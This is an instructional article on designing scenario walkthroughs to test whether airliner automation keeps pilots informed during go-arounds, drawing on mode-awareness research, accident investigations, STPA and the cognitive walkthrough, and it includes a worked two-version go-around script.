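# Scenario walkthroughs for testing whether automation keeps its operators informed

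## What happens in a go-around and what the crew needs to know

A go-around is the manoeuvre in which an aircraft breaks off its landing approach and climbs away, either by the crew's choice or on a controller's instruction. It is a normal procedure, but airline pilots seldom fly one. Werfelman (2014) reports in *What Goes Around* that the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, attributed the difficulty of go-arounds to their "rarity" and "complexity in terms of workload". In a modern airliner, automation carries out much of the manoeuvre and changes its behaviour several times during the climb.

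Designers of such automation have to find out whether its operators can tell what it is doing and what it will do next. One way is a scenario walkthrough, in which the designers step through a concrete situation and check at each moment what the operators could know.

### From the controller's call to the level-off

Kemény and Popp (2019), in *Working as One*, describe an ordinary go-around that goes slightly wrong. The cockpit appears to be an Airbus, judging by the controls they name. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, moves the flaps and landing gear on the other pilot's order, and monitors the flight. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle (which Airbus calls autothrust) sets engine power. The aircraft is descending along two radio beams, the localizer for the runway centreline and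 the glideslope for the descent path. The codes at the top of each pilot's main screen include LOC and G/S, which mean that the guidance is following both beams.

With the runway in plain sight, the tower controller withdraws the landing clearance and tells the crew to go around. Both pilots are surprised.

The pilot flying pushes the thrust levers all the way forward, to TOGA (take-off/go-around), and the engines go to maximum thrust. According to Airbus' *Flying a Go-Around Managing Energy*, the same movement disengages the approach guidance, engages the go-around guidance, and puts the flight management system, the computer that holds the route, into its go-around phase. On the screen, MAN TOGA, SRS and GA TRK replace G/S and LOC. MAN TOGA means that a pilot has set TOGA thrust by hand. SRS means that the pitch guidance is holding a target speed. GA TRK, as SmartCockpit's *A340 Go Around*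 explains, means that the guidance is holding the track the aircraft was on when the pilot selected TOGA.

Meanwhile the nose has to come up, to about 15° on an A320 with both engines running. In *Go Around Handling*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine, Norden says pilots should set that pitch before following the flight director, the bars on the screen that show how far to raise the nose or bank. The pilot flying calls for "go-around flaps" and the pilot monitoring retracts the flaps one step. The crew then reads the new codes aloud. When the instruments show a climb, the pilot monitoring calls "positive climb", the pilot flying orders "gear up", and the pilot monitoring raises the landing gear.

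That is the standard order. In Kemény and Popp's version, the controller is still giving instructions, telling the crew to turn immediately and level off lower than the published procedure says. The pilot monitoring reads this back and sets the new heading and altitude on the flight control unit, the panel through which crews give the autopilot short-term instructions. Pulling the heading knob selects the assigned heading, whereas pushing it selects NAV, which follows the published path that the controller has just cancelled. The flight director and autopilot take a moment to respond to the new settings, so the pilot flying turns and levels off by hand.

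The pilot flying forgets to order the gear up. The pilot monitoring raises it anyway, against company procedure, then sees the speed climbing towards the flap speed limit and calls "check speed". The pilot flying is wondering whether the published holding pattern still applies, and thinks the call is about the holding speed. The pilot monitoring starts to repeat "check speed", but the overspeed warning interrupts the call.

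Any go-around of this kind includes two more changes. At a set altitude, the code LVR CLB flashes and the pilot flying pulls the levers back to the climb position. In the reduced-thrust variant that Airbus calls a soft go-around, this movement engages the climb guidance and gives the autothrottle control of the engines. As the aircraft nears the altitude selected on the panel, the guidance switches to altitude capture (ALT*) without any action by the crew and flattens the climb.

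### Modes, annunciations and surprises

Each of those codes names a mode, which is a state of the automation that determines what it controls, what it aims for and how it responds to inputs. Cars have modes too. Some cruise controls hold a speed until a slower car appears ahead, then hold a gap. A driver who didn't notice the change will misjudge what happens when the other car pulls away. Airliners have many more modes, and several do nearly the same job.

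Pilots need the mode annunciation, the code on the screen, because other cues, such as the flight director bars, can look identical from one mode to the next. Billings (1991) writes in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that the bars made precise flying much easier, but that people worried early on that pilots would follow them and neglect the raw position data. He mentions a Delta DC-9 that hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston in very poor visibility. Its crew had probably followed a flight director that was not in approach mode, without checking it enough against the beams themselves.

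Pilots can miss the mode even when it is displayed. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), by a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains why. The mode codes are small text on a screen full of larger moving graphics of attitude, speed and altitude, and some appear only briefly. Designers draw a box around a new code or flash it for a few seconds, which helps a pilot who happens to be looking, but pilots often aren't looking when the autopilot is on. The team found that pilots are more likely to miss mode changes that follow from earlier programming or from crossing some limit, because no pilot has done or confirmed anything at the moment of the change.

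An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect. Norden describes one from a hazy morning approach. The captain decided to go around but stopped the thrust levers one notch short of TOGA. Thrust rose, the nose came up and the descent stopped, so it must have felt like a go-around to the crew. Four seconds later they engaged the autopilot. It was still in LAND mode, because only selecting TOGA would have changed the mode, and it pitched the aircraft down to regain the glideslope. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled back almost fully. The aircraft got down to 76 feet.

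Norden's explanation is that the thrust levers on these aircraft also select modes, and he wants training to make that clear. Crews do treat the levers as simple thrust controls. Airbus examined nearly 500,000 approaches for its 2014 account and found that crews going around from above 1,200 feet often adjusted the thrust without selecting TOGA. They had a reason, since a lightly loaded aircraft doesn't need maximum thrust at that height. But Airbus was also receiving reports of unexpected trajectories, so it introduced a separate technique for abandoning an approach without TOGA.

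### Four questions

An operator is informed, in the sense that matters for a walkthrough, if he or she can answer four questions about the automation at any given moment:

1. What is it doing?
2. Why is it doing that?
3. What will it do next?
4. What would make it stop or change?

The first three questions began as complaints from airline pilots. Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami, heard versions of them as automated cockpits came into service in the 1980s. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The crews liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how the automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. The FAA team kept hearing the same questions in the mid-1990s. By 2019, when the Australian regulator CASA published its training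 booklet *Safety behaviours*, the questions had become a standing joke among pilots.

Billings, a NASA researcher, turned the complaint into a design requirement. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. Commanding an operation requires being involved in it, which in turn requires information. Pilots must therefore be able to monitor the automation, which is possible only if it is predictable, since a pilot who does not know what normal behaviour looks like cannot spot a failure. He added that an explanation should be readily available when the reason for a system's state is unclear. Of the first three questions, cockpit displays are least helpful for this "why" question, because a code such as G/S names a behaviour without giving the reason for it.

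The fourth question comes instead from the FAA team's recommendation that manuals and training explain when the autopilot or autothrottle will engage, when it will not, and when it will disengage or revert to another mode. The team noted that much of this information was already in print but scattered across several volumes.

Airbus' *Non-Engagement of the Go-Around Modes in CLEAN Flaps Configuration* describes an incident that shows why the go-around should be included with the other three scenarios. An A319 was descending on the glideslope too fast, with the autopilot on and the flaps still retracted. At about 1,300 feet and 240 knots, the crew correctly pushed the thrust levers to TOGA. On the A320 family, the go-around modes engage only if the slats or flaps are out. Both were retracted, so thrust increased to maximum while the autopilot kept following the glideslope towards the ground.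 Airbus says the crew took 30 seconds to react and disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft reached 312 knots at 600 feet before it climbed away.

The display was accurate throughout and still showed LOC and G/S, and Airbus is right that close monitoring would have caught the problem sooner. But a pilot could have read both codes correctly without knowing why TOGA had not replaced them, or that the flaps were involved. According to Airbus's training manual, LVR CLB flashes in this situation. In an ordinary go-around, the same flashing code prompts the pilot to reduce thrust after the initial climb. Airbus has since planned a change to the logic so that the modes will also engage with flaps retracted if the aircraft is below 2,500 feet above the ground and below its selected altitude.

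Human factors researchers use the broader term "situation awareness" for knowing the current state, understanding it and being able to predict what comes next. It also includes awareness of terrain, weather and other traffic. The four questions cover the part that concerns the automation.

### Being informed and being busy

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to what the operator can handle. A crew with less to do sometimes knows more about what is going on, but not always. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HREV operated by French Bee* examines a 2020 go-around at Orly in which the captain, who was monitoring, took over the controls late, after the flap and gear changes were done. The BEA calls that pattern typical.

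But the two can also move in opposite directions. In Kemény and Popp's scenario, the pilot flying levels off and turns by hand, and the effort makes him miss the gear call. If the autopilot levelled off for him, his workload would fall and he might well remember the gear. However, he would be less likely to answer the first question correctly, because a pilot who levels off by hand knows that the aircraft is levelling off, whereas with the autopilot flying he has to notice four characters, ALT*, on a screen he may not be watching.

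The FAA team came across a proposal that would have widened this gap. It suggested no longer annunciating short-lived states such as altitude capture, since crews cannot select them and need not act on them. Crews would have had less to read, but the team disagreed because it believed a crew should know about any state that could alter the aircraft's behaviour or its response to their inputs. Doing more to keep crews informed can also have drawbacks. Some airlines and manufacturers have crews call out every mode change, while others find the practice burdensome and possibly distracting.

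Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automated cockpits demand less physical work and more planning, choosing and monitoring, and that total workload could go up or down. Billings reports that automation tends to reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and can add to it during climbs and descents near airports, when it is already high. He leaves open whether this is inherent in automation or the result of clumsy interfaces.

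Regulators were slow to separate workload from mode awareness. In 1996 workload was still the main human performance consideration in the US design rules for airliners. *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement* cites the older general rule, which requires that a crew be able to do its job "without unreasonable concentration or fatigue". A cockpit could meet that rule and still leave its pilots unsure which mode the automation was in. A newer rule, 25.1302, gives evaluators a stronger basis for raising such problems.

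### What a walkthrough is

In a walkthrough, reviewers inspect a design step by step against a scenario, without anyone performing the task for real. A scenario is a task and the situation in which it must be done, such as a go-around in particular weather with a late instruction. The reviewers need the script, the automation's rules for changing mode, and pictures of the display. At each step they write down what the automation would be doing and what the screen would show, then try to answer the four questions from the screen and what a trained pilot could fairly be expected to remember. If they can't answer a question, they record an issue, which is a named way the design can fail its operator.

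A walkthrough can find a problem like the A319's without any equipment. The reviewers reach "levers to TOGA", look up the conditions for the go-around modes, see that the flaps condition is unmet, and notice that the display shows nothing about flaps. But they find the problem only if the script has the flaps retracted. Airbus's procedures call for some flap to be extended by the start of the final approach, so a scriptwriter who follows them would never put the aircraft in that state.

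A computer model does not depend on the scriptwriter in the same way, because a program given the automation's logic in formal terms can search every combination of flap, lever and mode in the model, including ones nobody thought of. Other models estimate how much the crew has to do and how long it takes. The results are only as good as what the modeller put in, and a search through the mode logic does not show whether a tired pilot would notice a code changing.

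For that, pilots have to fly. In a simulator trial they perform the task in real time, and evaluators measure what they notice, miss and misunderstand. Such a trial needs a working prototype and people's time, and it can cover only a few scenarios. It also tends to come late. Feary and colleagues recommend matching the method to the maturity of the design, because problems found early are cheaper to fix. The order of work follows from that:

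1. Choose the scenarios and write the script.
2. Walk through the design on paper and record the issues.
3. Check mathematically whether the display shows enough to tell apart the states that matter.
4. Estimate the crew's workload.
5. Add bad weather and late or changed instructions.
6. Run the scenario again with too few controllers.
7. Test with pilots and controllers, and decide whether the design passes.

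## Choosing the scenarios and writing the script

The sensible place to start is the record of what has already gone wrong, because few designers would have thought to script the A319's go-around with its flaps retracted before a crew flew one. French investigators have collected much of that record for go-arounds.

### What crews lost track of

Three fatal accidents in 2009 and 2010, at Moroni, Monterrey and Tripoli, prompted the BEA's *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), known as ASAGA. The investigators looked for events in which a crew lost control of the flight path during a go-around, or tried to climb away near the ground without the go-around mode engaged. They found 21 among 20,490 occurrences in the database of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and four more in their own files. By their count, accidents of this kind killed 954 people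 between 1985 and 2010, or 3.7% of all deaths in public air transport. The true total is probably higher than 25 events, because US investigators keep no detailed records of events abroad involving American-built aircraft.

The BEA examined sixteen events more closely. In all of them, something disrupted the crew soon after thrust increased, such as a wrong altitude on the panel, a technical fault or a controller's instruction. All but one of the aircraft had two engines. Such aircraft are light at the end of a flight and have far more thrust than they need, so a go-around happens fast. In six events, the display showed modes that did not belong in a go-around. In nine, the pilot monitoring did the first few tasks and then failed to monitor the flight properly.

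One of the sixteen is evidently the hazy-morning approach that Norden describes. The BEA adds that the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and that the aircraft pitched down each time. He believed he had put the levers in TOGA.

The BEA also surveyed airline pilots, mainly through French and British airlines, and 831 completed the questionnaire. More than half had flown no more than four go-arounds in either role. Their most common difficulties were capturing the level-off altitude, which 49% called difficult or very difficult, and managing the automation (46%). Only 12% said the same about reaching and holding the right pitch, but when the BEA asked instructors about the pilots they trained, 58% called pitch difficult. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the pilots mostly described real flights and the instructors simulated ones. Still, a designer who relied on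 pilots' own accounts might leave pitch out of the script.

### Eleven crews who did not know what was coming

The BEA put crews in simulators to see what pilots look at and what they miss. It analysed eleven sessions of three go-arounds each, five in a Boeing 777 and six in an Airbus A330. The BEA told the crews it was studying how pilots scan their instruments on a standard flight from Bordeaux to Lyon. Near Lyon, the controller changed the runway, which added to the crew's workload. When the aircraft was below 200 feet, the controller ordered a go-around because of traffic on the runway, and told the crew to turn left to heading 340 and climb to 2,500 feet. The published procedure was to climb straight ahead to 5,000 feet.

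All eleven crews started the go-around competently, setting the thrust, engaging the go-around mode and retracting the flaps one step. But of the ten crews who heard the heading and altitude in the same message as the order to go around, none read the whole message back correctly straight away, and seven had to ask for part of it again. These ten crews took 20 to 41 seconds to set the new altitude on the panel, and by then some were already above it.

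On the A330, the guidance changed mode five or six times in an average go-around, which lasted a minute and a half. One crew had nine changes. Eight of the eleven pilots flying called out the first set of modes, but after that hardly anyone read the mode display.

Two of these sessions would make good scripts as they stand. In one, the pilot monitoring set heading 240 instead of 340. The pilot flying checked that heading mode was on, followed the flight director, and flew towards the wrong heading for 11 seconds until the controller spoke up. The mode was right and the aircraft was following it. The BEA points out that the pilots' memory was the only record of the correct heading in the cockpit.

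In the other session, a crew set a target altitude of 2,500 feet while climbing through 3,300. The guidance then dropped its climb mode and held the current rate of climb, 3,800 feet a minute, which took the aircraft further from the target. The panel still showed 2,500. The aircraft overshot by 1,400 feet, and the altitude warning sounded for 40 seconds. Some crews had trouble spotting the mode change because they expected the automation to act on the altitude they had just set.

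The BEA also tracked the pilots' eyes. During the first go-around, the pilot flying spent about half the time looking at the artificial horizon and 6% looking at the mode display. The pilot monitoring also spent about 6% on the mode display, but 17% on the panel, sometimes for ten seconds or more without a break. These figures show where the pilots looked, not necessarily what they took in. In the third go-around, flown with the autopilot on, the pilot flying spent 11.6% of the time on the mode display, nearly double the share in the first. The autopilot may have been the reason, but by then the pilots had swapped roles and flown two go-arounds, and this time they had no changed instructions to deal with.

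Only one crew reported no difficulty. The controller had accidentally given them the instruction in two separate messages. They still set 3,000 feet instead of 2,500 and climbed 500 feet too high. A designer who asked only whether that crew had felt overloaded would have missed the problem.

When an aircraft accelerates and its pilots can't see outside, they can feel that the nose is rising when it isn't, and push it down. The BEA lists this "somatogravic" illusion as a factor in four of its sixteen events and a suspected factor in two more. Training simulators don't reproduce the illusion properly, but in a walkthrough on paper, reviewers can at least ask what on the display would contradict the feeling.

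### Nagoya: a go-around the crew did not want

In the BEA's sessions the crew intended to go around and the automation was set to do so, but at Nagoya on 26 April 1994 the automation began a go-around the crew did not intend. The first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 was flying the approach by hand when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the glideslope. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the go-around mode, but the crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active.

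The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the glideslope. The autopilot was commanding a climb, so it countered him by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, further towards nose-up. Pushing on the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode, though a pilot might reasonably have expected it to. By the time the captain took over, the autopilot was off, but the stabiliser was close to its limit. He abandoned the landing, thrust rose again, and the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

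The BEA describes the same problem in general terms. If an aircraft is slow, with the stabiliser near full nose-up and high thrust, even pushing the elevator fully nose-down may not stop the nose from rising. The pilot has to reduce thrust, which is unnatural in a go-around, or move the stabiliser. The BEA adds that pilots seldom adjust the stabiliser themselves any more, because the automation does it.

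Most go-around scripts begin with a decision to go around, so they would not reproduce the Nagoya accident. A script that does has to start with a crew that intends to land and an automated system that has begun to climb. Reviewers can then ask whether the display shows the crew that the system is set to climb while they are trying to land, and whether it shows the first officer how his pushing on the control column is affecting the stabiliser.

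### Deciding what to sample

Designers cannot test every situation, so they have to choose. For a new display or automated function, they should include normal use, conditions at the edge of what the design can handle, and faults. They should also include situations in which the new device affects another part of the job or is affected by one. The go-around provides examples of each.

| Kind of situation | Go-around example | Where it comes from |
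|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Published route, autopilot on, no changed instructions | The BEA's third simulated go-around |
| Edge of the design | Go-around begun a few hundred feet below the level-off altitude | New York, 2010 |
| Fault | Blocked sensors disable the stall protection | Perpignan, 2008 |
| Effect on or from other work | Setting the panel keeps the pilot monitoring from watching the flight path | The BEA's first simulated go-around |

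Feary and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the tasks. Designers can cover every new function of the system, or every new feature of its interface. They can also concentrate on tasks that have led to accidents, or on the most frequent and important ones. Choosing frequent and important tasks is the weakest approach for finding surprises, because crews have probably trained for them, and Feary and colleagues warn that it may cover less of the display.

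The scenario writer can then set the same task in different circumstances. Feary and colleagues list time pressure, distraction, poor visibility, conflicting goals and many others, and recommend combining several in one scenario. Two items on their list directly concern whether operators are informed. One is a violated expectation, such as an autopilot that pitches down after the crew has added thrust. The other is the "garden path", in which early signs point to a plausible but wrong explanation. The captain on the hazy morning was misled in this way, because the aircraft's first response looked like a go-around.

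Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2019), in *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft*, advise starting with the issue and then picking a set of scenarios that together assess it. This is a useful check on scenarios collected from old accidents, which may cover one issue five times and another not at all. A matrix of scenarios against issues, which is part of the paper inspection, makes the gaps easy to see.

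Practical limits narrow the choice further. Krutein and Boyle (2023), in *Systematic approach for the design of flight simulator studies*, select scenarios using historical data, the feasibility of capturing a change in behaviour, the constraints of the simulator and what pilots have been trained to do. The simulator's constraints make the somatogravic illusion a poor subject for an ordinary simulator, however often it appears in accident reports.

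### Why procedures are not enough

Written procedures are the easiest source of tasks. They give the steps, the order and the person responsible, so a scriptwriter can copy them almost directly. But they describe only what happens when people follow them, and in the BEA's simulators no crew followed the go-around procedure exactly.

Following the go-around procedure would not rule out trouble, because two ordinary events can happen at once. In September 2006, an A320 was approaching Naples on autopilot. On that type of approach, the autopilot is designed to disconnect 50 feet below the minimum altitude. It disconnected just as the crew pushed the thrust levers to TOGA (take-off/go-around). The co-pilot, who was flying, did not notice. The captain did, but he assumed the co-pilot had chosen to fly by hand. Neither pilot touched the sidestick for 21 seconds, and the nose sank below the horizon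 while the engines were at high thrust. A scriptwriter who read the go-around procedure and the autopilot manual separately would find nothing wrong in either.

In October 2010, the captain of an A380 at New York ordered a go-around at 480 feet, on a runway where the go-around altitude was only 1,000 feet. The guidance started levelling off at 660 feet, while the aircraft was climbing at more than 3,000 feet a minute. The captain spent 13 of the manoeuvre's 45 seconds on the radio asking for a higher altitude, and the aircraft climbed through 1,000 feet with the thrust levers still too far forward.

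Design documents help with such cases because they give the conditions for every mode change, including changes that no procedure mentions. A scriptwriter can take each condition and ask what would make it true at a bad moment. At Naples the condition was an altitude, and the aircraft met it at the start of the go-around. Incident reports show which of these combinations have already surprised someone, but they can't cover a function that no airline has flown yet.

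### Planning the unexpected

An off-nominal event is anything outside the expected course of an operation, from a late instruction to an equipment failure. Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, describe a method for including such events in a test. They developed it in studies of cockpit displays for taxiing.

They had met engineers with two opposite habits. One wanted no surprises before the very last trial, for fear of spoiling the data on normal use. Two others were testing alerting systems and had put an alert into every trial, or about nine in ten, so as not to waste simulator time. Both had a point, but a pilot who expects an alert on every run will sit waiting for it. The method tries to get both kinds of data from one test:

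1. List the interactions that could go wrong, in four classes: unexpected changes in the environment or operation, dealings with other people, dealings with other equipment, and failures of the system under test. Experts and future users suggest examples and rate how critical each is.
2. Identify the psychological problem behind the critical examples, such as complacency, and devise an event that would expose it. Decide what to measure.
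3. Rate each event as low, medium or high in disruptiveness, considering both the participant's task at the time and the trials that follow.
4. Place the events in the test. About 80–90% of trials should be normal, and the rest should contain events of low or moderate disruptiveness. A highly disruptive event goes in the final trial.

The rating in step 3 depends on how the participant will interpret the event afterwards. In one of Foyle and Hooey's studies, a controller sent the aircraft to the wrong concourse. They rated this low because amended clearances are routine. In another event, an aircraft missing from the electronic map crossed in front of the participant, who had to brake hard. They rated this only moderate because pilots blamed the airport's surveillance and kept trusting the map. They gave the high rating to a fault in which the captain's head-up display showed a wrong route.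 The first officer had no such display, and one first officer sharply told the captain to communicate more. A crew in that mood would not have behaved normally in the next trial.

For a go-around, a lower altitude assigned by the controller would probably rate as low or moderate, since pilots in the BEA's survey often mentioned such changes. A TOGA selection that fails to engage the go-around modes would have to come last. Such an event yields only one observation per participant, which is seldom enough to compare two displays statistically. Foyle and Hooey still recommend including one, because a few surprised crews can reveal something nobody had thought to measure.

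### Working down from a hazard

The first step of that method depends on what experts can think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method taught at MIT, gives them more prompting. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that send commands and receive feedback. They then list the commands that would be unsafe in some context and explain how each could come about. In STPA, "scenario" means such a causal explanation, not a script.

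Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these explanations into four classes:

- The feedback correctly showed the situation, but the controller gave the unsafe command anyway.
- The feedback did not adequately show the situation.
- The controller gave a proper command, but it did not get through properly.
- The command got through, but the controlled process did not respond properly.

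His example is the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs deployed and shook, and the footpad sensors sent a brief touchdown signal. The computer shut down the engines, and the lander fell to the surface at about 50 miles an hour. The vibration was within the design limits, the sensors sent the signal they were supposed to send, and the computer followed its specification. The safety assessment had concentrated on component failures and overlooked that the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines on unless there was an active landing indication.

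The same questions work on the A319 incident. The crew's unsafe action is leaving the autopilot engaged when it is still following the glideslope after TOGA. Under the second class, the analysts ask whether the display adequately shows that the go-around modes haven't engaged. Under the first, they assume that it does and ask why a competent crew might still leave the autopilot on. Perhaps the pilots are watching the speed, or they mistake the flashing LVR CLB for the one they see in every go-around. The scriptwriter can use each answer in the script. STPA also covers Nagoya, since it has analysts look for two controllers sending conflicting commands to the same process.

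Thomas reports that his approach is more rigorous and repeatable than the older, looser way of building scenarios and often catches flaws nobody knew about, but that it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach. Although he is judging his own method, its structure is clearly useful here because it separates a display that lacks information from one that has the information but still leaves the crew with the wrong idea.

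STPA helps find the event to test, but it doesn't determine how many normal approaches should come before the bad one, or whether a crew will trust the autopilot afterwards. Foyle and Hooey's off-nominal testing method addresses these staging questions and helps decide where to put the event, so the two methods work well together.

In NUREG-0711, its guidance for reviewing control-room designs, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects test scenarios to span plant conditions, staff tasks and factors such as fatigue and high workload. It also warns against favouring scenarios that can only turn out well, are easy to run, or resemble textbook accidents. The same warning could apply to aviation, where the textbook case is the standard go-around with a failed engine. In the BEA's survey, 85% of pilots felt well enough trained for that, but almost half did not feel well enough trained for a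 go-around with all engines working.

### The predictability trap

Suppose an evaluator stops the simulator five seconds after the pilot selects TOGA and asks which vertical mode is active. A trained Airbus pilot knows that SRS follows TOGA and could answer correctly with the screen off, so the answer would not be evidence that the display works. On the A319 with its flaps retracted, the same pilot would still answer SRS and be wrong.

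Repetition creates the same problem. Foyle and Hooey warn that if aircraft cut across a participant's path more than two or three times in a day, the participant starts looking out for the next one, and the task changes from taxiing to avoiding collisions. The BEA suspected that crews would learn from the first of its three go-arounds and be less startled by the later ones, so it analysed the first in most detail.

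Even when 80–90% of trials are normal, problems occur more often in the test than in real operation. The BEA puts the rate of go-arounds at two to four per thousand flights, and a long-haul crew flies about one every five to ten years. If one simulated approach in ten ends in a go-around, the crew flies them at least 25 times as often as in airline service.

A cover story like the BEA's helps, although it can't make a go-around wholly unexpected, because the airlines' procedures require crews to brief the go-around before they land. The BEA's crews did so, but they could not have predicted the new heading and altitude.

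A more reliable defence is to write scripts in pairs that are identical until one condition differs and changes the correct answer. For example, TOGA engages the go-around modes in only one version. A participant who answers from habit will get one of them wrong. It also helps to put the questions to a few pilots who have read the script up to each question but can't see the display. If they do as well as the pilots who can see it, the questions need rewriting.

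Reviewers working on paper can fall into the trap more easily than pilots, because they may have the whole script in front of them. Whoever wrote the script should hide the column that describes the automation, show the reviewers a picture of the display at each step, and reveal what the automation was doing only after they have written down their answers.

### A worked script

The script below is an illustration set at an imaginary airport. Its times and heights are round numbers loosely based on the BEA's A330 sessions. Before using such a script, a team would have to check every mode change against the logic of the aircraft involved.

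A lightly loaded Airbus twinjet is approaching a runway at sea level. The pilot flying is following the flight director by hand, with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. The flaps and gear are down. The published go-around runs straight ahead to 4,000 feet, and the crew has set that altitude on the panel. Once established, the climb averages about 3,600 feet a minute. The thrust reduction and the change to the next climb mode happen at 1,500 feet.

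Two codes are new. OP CLB (open climb) means the guidance is climbing to the altitude on the panel, and V/S (vertical speed) means it is holding a rate of climb or descent.

For the unexpected event, the controller finds traffic crossing above and assigns a lower altitude. The script then splits into two versions, depending on how soon the pilot monitoring sets that altitude.

| Time and height | Trigger | Automation and display | Pilot flying should know | Pilot monitoring should know |
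|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 s, 550 ft | Crew continues the approach | LOC and G/S; guidance follows both beams | Landing comes next; TOGA would start a go-around | The same, and that 4,000 ft is on the panel |
| 0 s, 200 ft | Controller: vehicle on runway, go around | LAND, which replaced LOC and G/S below 400 ft; no change yet | The guidance will aim for the runway until TOGA is selected | The same |
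| +3 s | Pilot flying selects TOGA and raises the nose | MAN TOGA, SRS, GA TRK | Thrust is at maximum; the guidance holds speed and track and will level off at 4,000 ft | All three codes have changed; flaps come up one step |
| +8 s, 300 ft | Positive climb; gear up | No mode change | The climb is established | The same; the next flap speed limit is approaching |
| **+12 s, 500 ft** | **Unexpected: controller limits the climb to 2,500 ft** | **No change; the panel still shows 4,000 ft** | **The limit is 2,500 ft, but the guidance will climb through it** | **The same, and that only a new panel setting will change the target** |
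| +28 s, 1,500 ft | Aircraft reaches the set height | LVR CLB flashes; OP CLB replaces SRS | The levers must come back; the climb continues to the panel altitude | Whether that altitude is now 2,500 ft or still 4,000 ft |
| Version A: +32 s, 1,700 ft | Pilot monitoring sets 2,500 ft | ALT* soon replaces OP CLB | The aircraft is levelling off at 2,500 ft | The same |
| Version B: +50 s, 2,800 ft | Pilot monitoring sets 2,500 ft | V/S replaces OP CLB; the guidance holds the current climb | The aircraft will not level off unless a pilot acts | The same, although the panel shows 2,500 ft |

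The pilot monitoring completes the same setting in both versions, 20 seconds after the controller's call in version A and 38 seconds after it in version B. Both times are within the range of the BEA's crews. The guidance levels the aircraft off in version A but holds the climb in version B, where a pilot who follows the flight director bars keeps climbing towards the traffic.

The answers to the four questions also differ in version B. A pilot who looks at the display can see what the automation is doing, because V/S appears with a rate of climb beside it, but can't tell from the display why OP CLB disappeared. From the 2,500 on the panel, the pilot could wrongly predict what will happen next. The pilots also have to remember that they must choose another mode to change what the automation is doing, as the BEA's crews did when they selected an open descent to get back down. Reviewers would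 record at least one issue: the display shows a target while the guidance is taking the aircraft away from it.

The script also needs to include the controller. When the pilot monitoring reads back "2,500 feet", the controller knows the crew has heard the instruction, but not that anyone has set it. In the BEA's wrong-heading case, the crew had read back 340 but set 240. In version B, the controller may discover the problem only when the radar shows the aircraft passing 2,500 feet.

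In a simulator, the controller should give the lower altitude when the aircraft passes 500 feet, not 12 seconds after the first call, because crews climb at different rates. The evaluators can't control how quickly the pilot monitoring sets the panel, so some crews will reach version A and others version B, and the evaluators have to note which. If too few reach version B, the controller can make the second call later. In a paper walkthrough, the reviewers go through both versions.

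The script should also specify the controller's exact words and the reply if the crew asks for a repeat. The BEA gave the instructor running its simulator a detailed script, but one crew still received its instruction in two parts, which made that session hard to compare with the rest. For the same reason, a first version should have good weather, a full crew and enough controllers. Once the team knows how the design behaves under those conditions, it can add worse weather, later clearances and missing staff one at a time.

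## Inspecting the design on paper, step by step

Once a team has a script, it can inspect the design long before it has a simulator to fly. Much of what people know about doing this well comes from ordinary software, especially from a method called the cognitive walkthrough.

### From cash machines to cockpits

Peter Polson, Clayton Lewis, John Rieman and Cathleen Wharton developed the cognitive walkthrough in the early 1990s for "walk-up-and-use" machines, such as cash dispensers and museum kiosks, whose users get no training and learn by exploring. Such a user has a goal, looks for a control that seems to lead towards it, tries it and checks whether anything useful happened. Reviewers go through these steps for an imaginary user and look for places where the user would get stuck.

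Before they start, they have to know who the users are and what those users already know, which tasks to cover, and what the screen looks like at each point. They also need the correct sequence of actions for every task, since otherwise they can't tell when a user would stray from it. Then they take the actions one at a time. The Usability BoK, an online handbook for usability specialists, uses the questions from a shortened 1994 version of the method:

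1. Is the user aiming for the result that this step produces?
2. Can the user see that the interface offers the action needed?
3. Does the user connect that action with the result he or she wants?
4. Once the action is done, can the user tell that the task has moved forward?

If the reviewers can't tell a believable story in which the answer is yes, they have found a problem.

In version B of the go-around script, the pilot monitoring sets 2,500 feet on the panel when the aircraft is already at 2,800. Reviewers can easily answer yes to the first three questions, because the controller has just assigned that altitude and the pilot uses the altitude knob on every flight. They might well answer yes to the fourth too, because the panel now shows 2,500. But the aircraft is still climbing and will not level off. Reviewers will catch this with the fourth question only if they consider the setting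 and its effect on the flight path separately.

Another difficulty is that all four questions concern something the user does, and automation often changes mode when nobody has done anything. For example, no pilot acts when altitude capture begins, so a walkthrough made only of pilot actions has no step for it. For a flight deck, the reviewers should add a step for every change the automation makes by itself, where they can ask whether the crew could still explain and predict what the automation is doing.

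Pilots, unlike kiosk users, are also trained, and reviewers have to decide how much that training excuses. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001), in *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit*, report on 102 tasks that pilots do with the Boeing 777's flight management system. Pilots had to memorise a sequence of actions for 74% of these tasks, and for 46% of the tasks that come up less than once in 20 flights. Citing earlier experiments, they put the chance of completing a step below 50% if the step has no visual cue and the person seldom performs it. Go-arounds are much rarer than one flight in 20, so "the pilot learned that in training" is a weak answer in a go-around walkthrough.

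### A matrix of scenarios and issues

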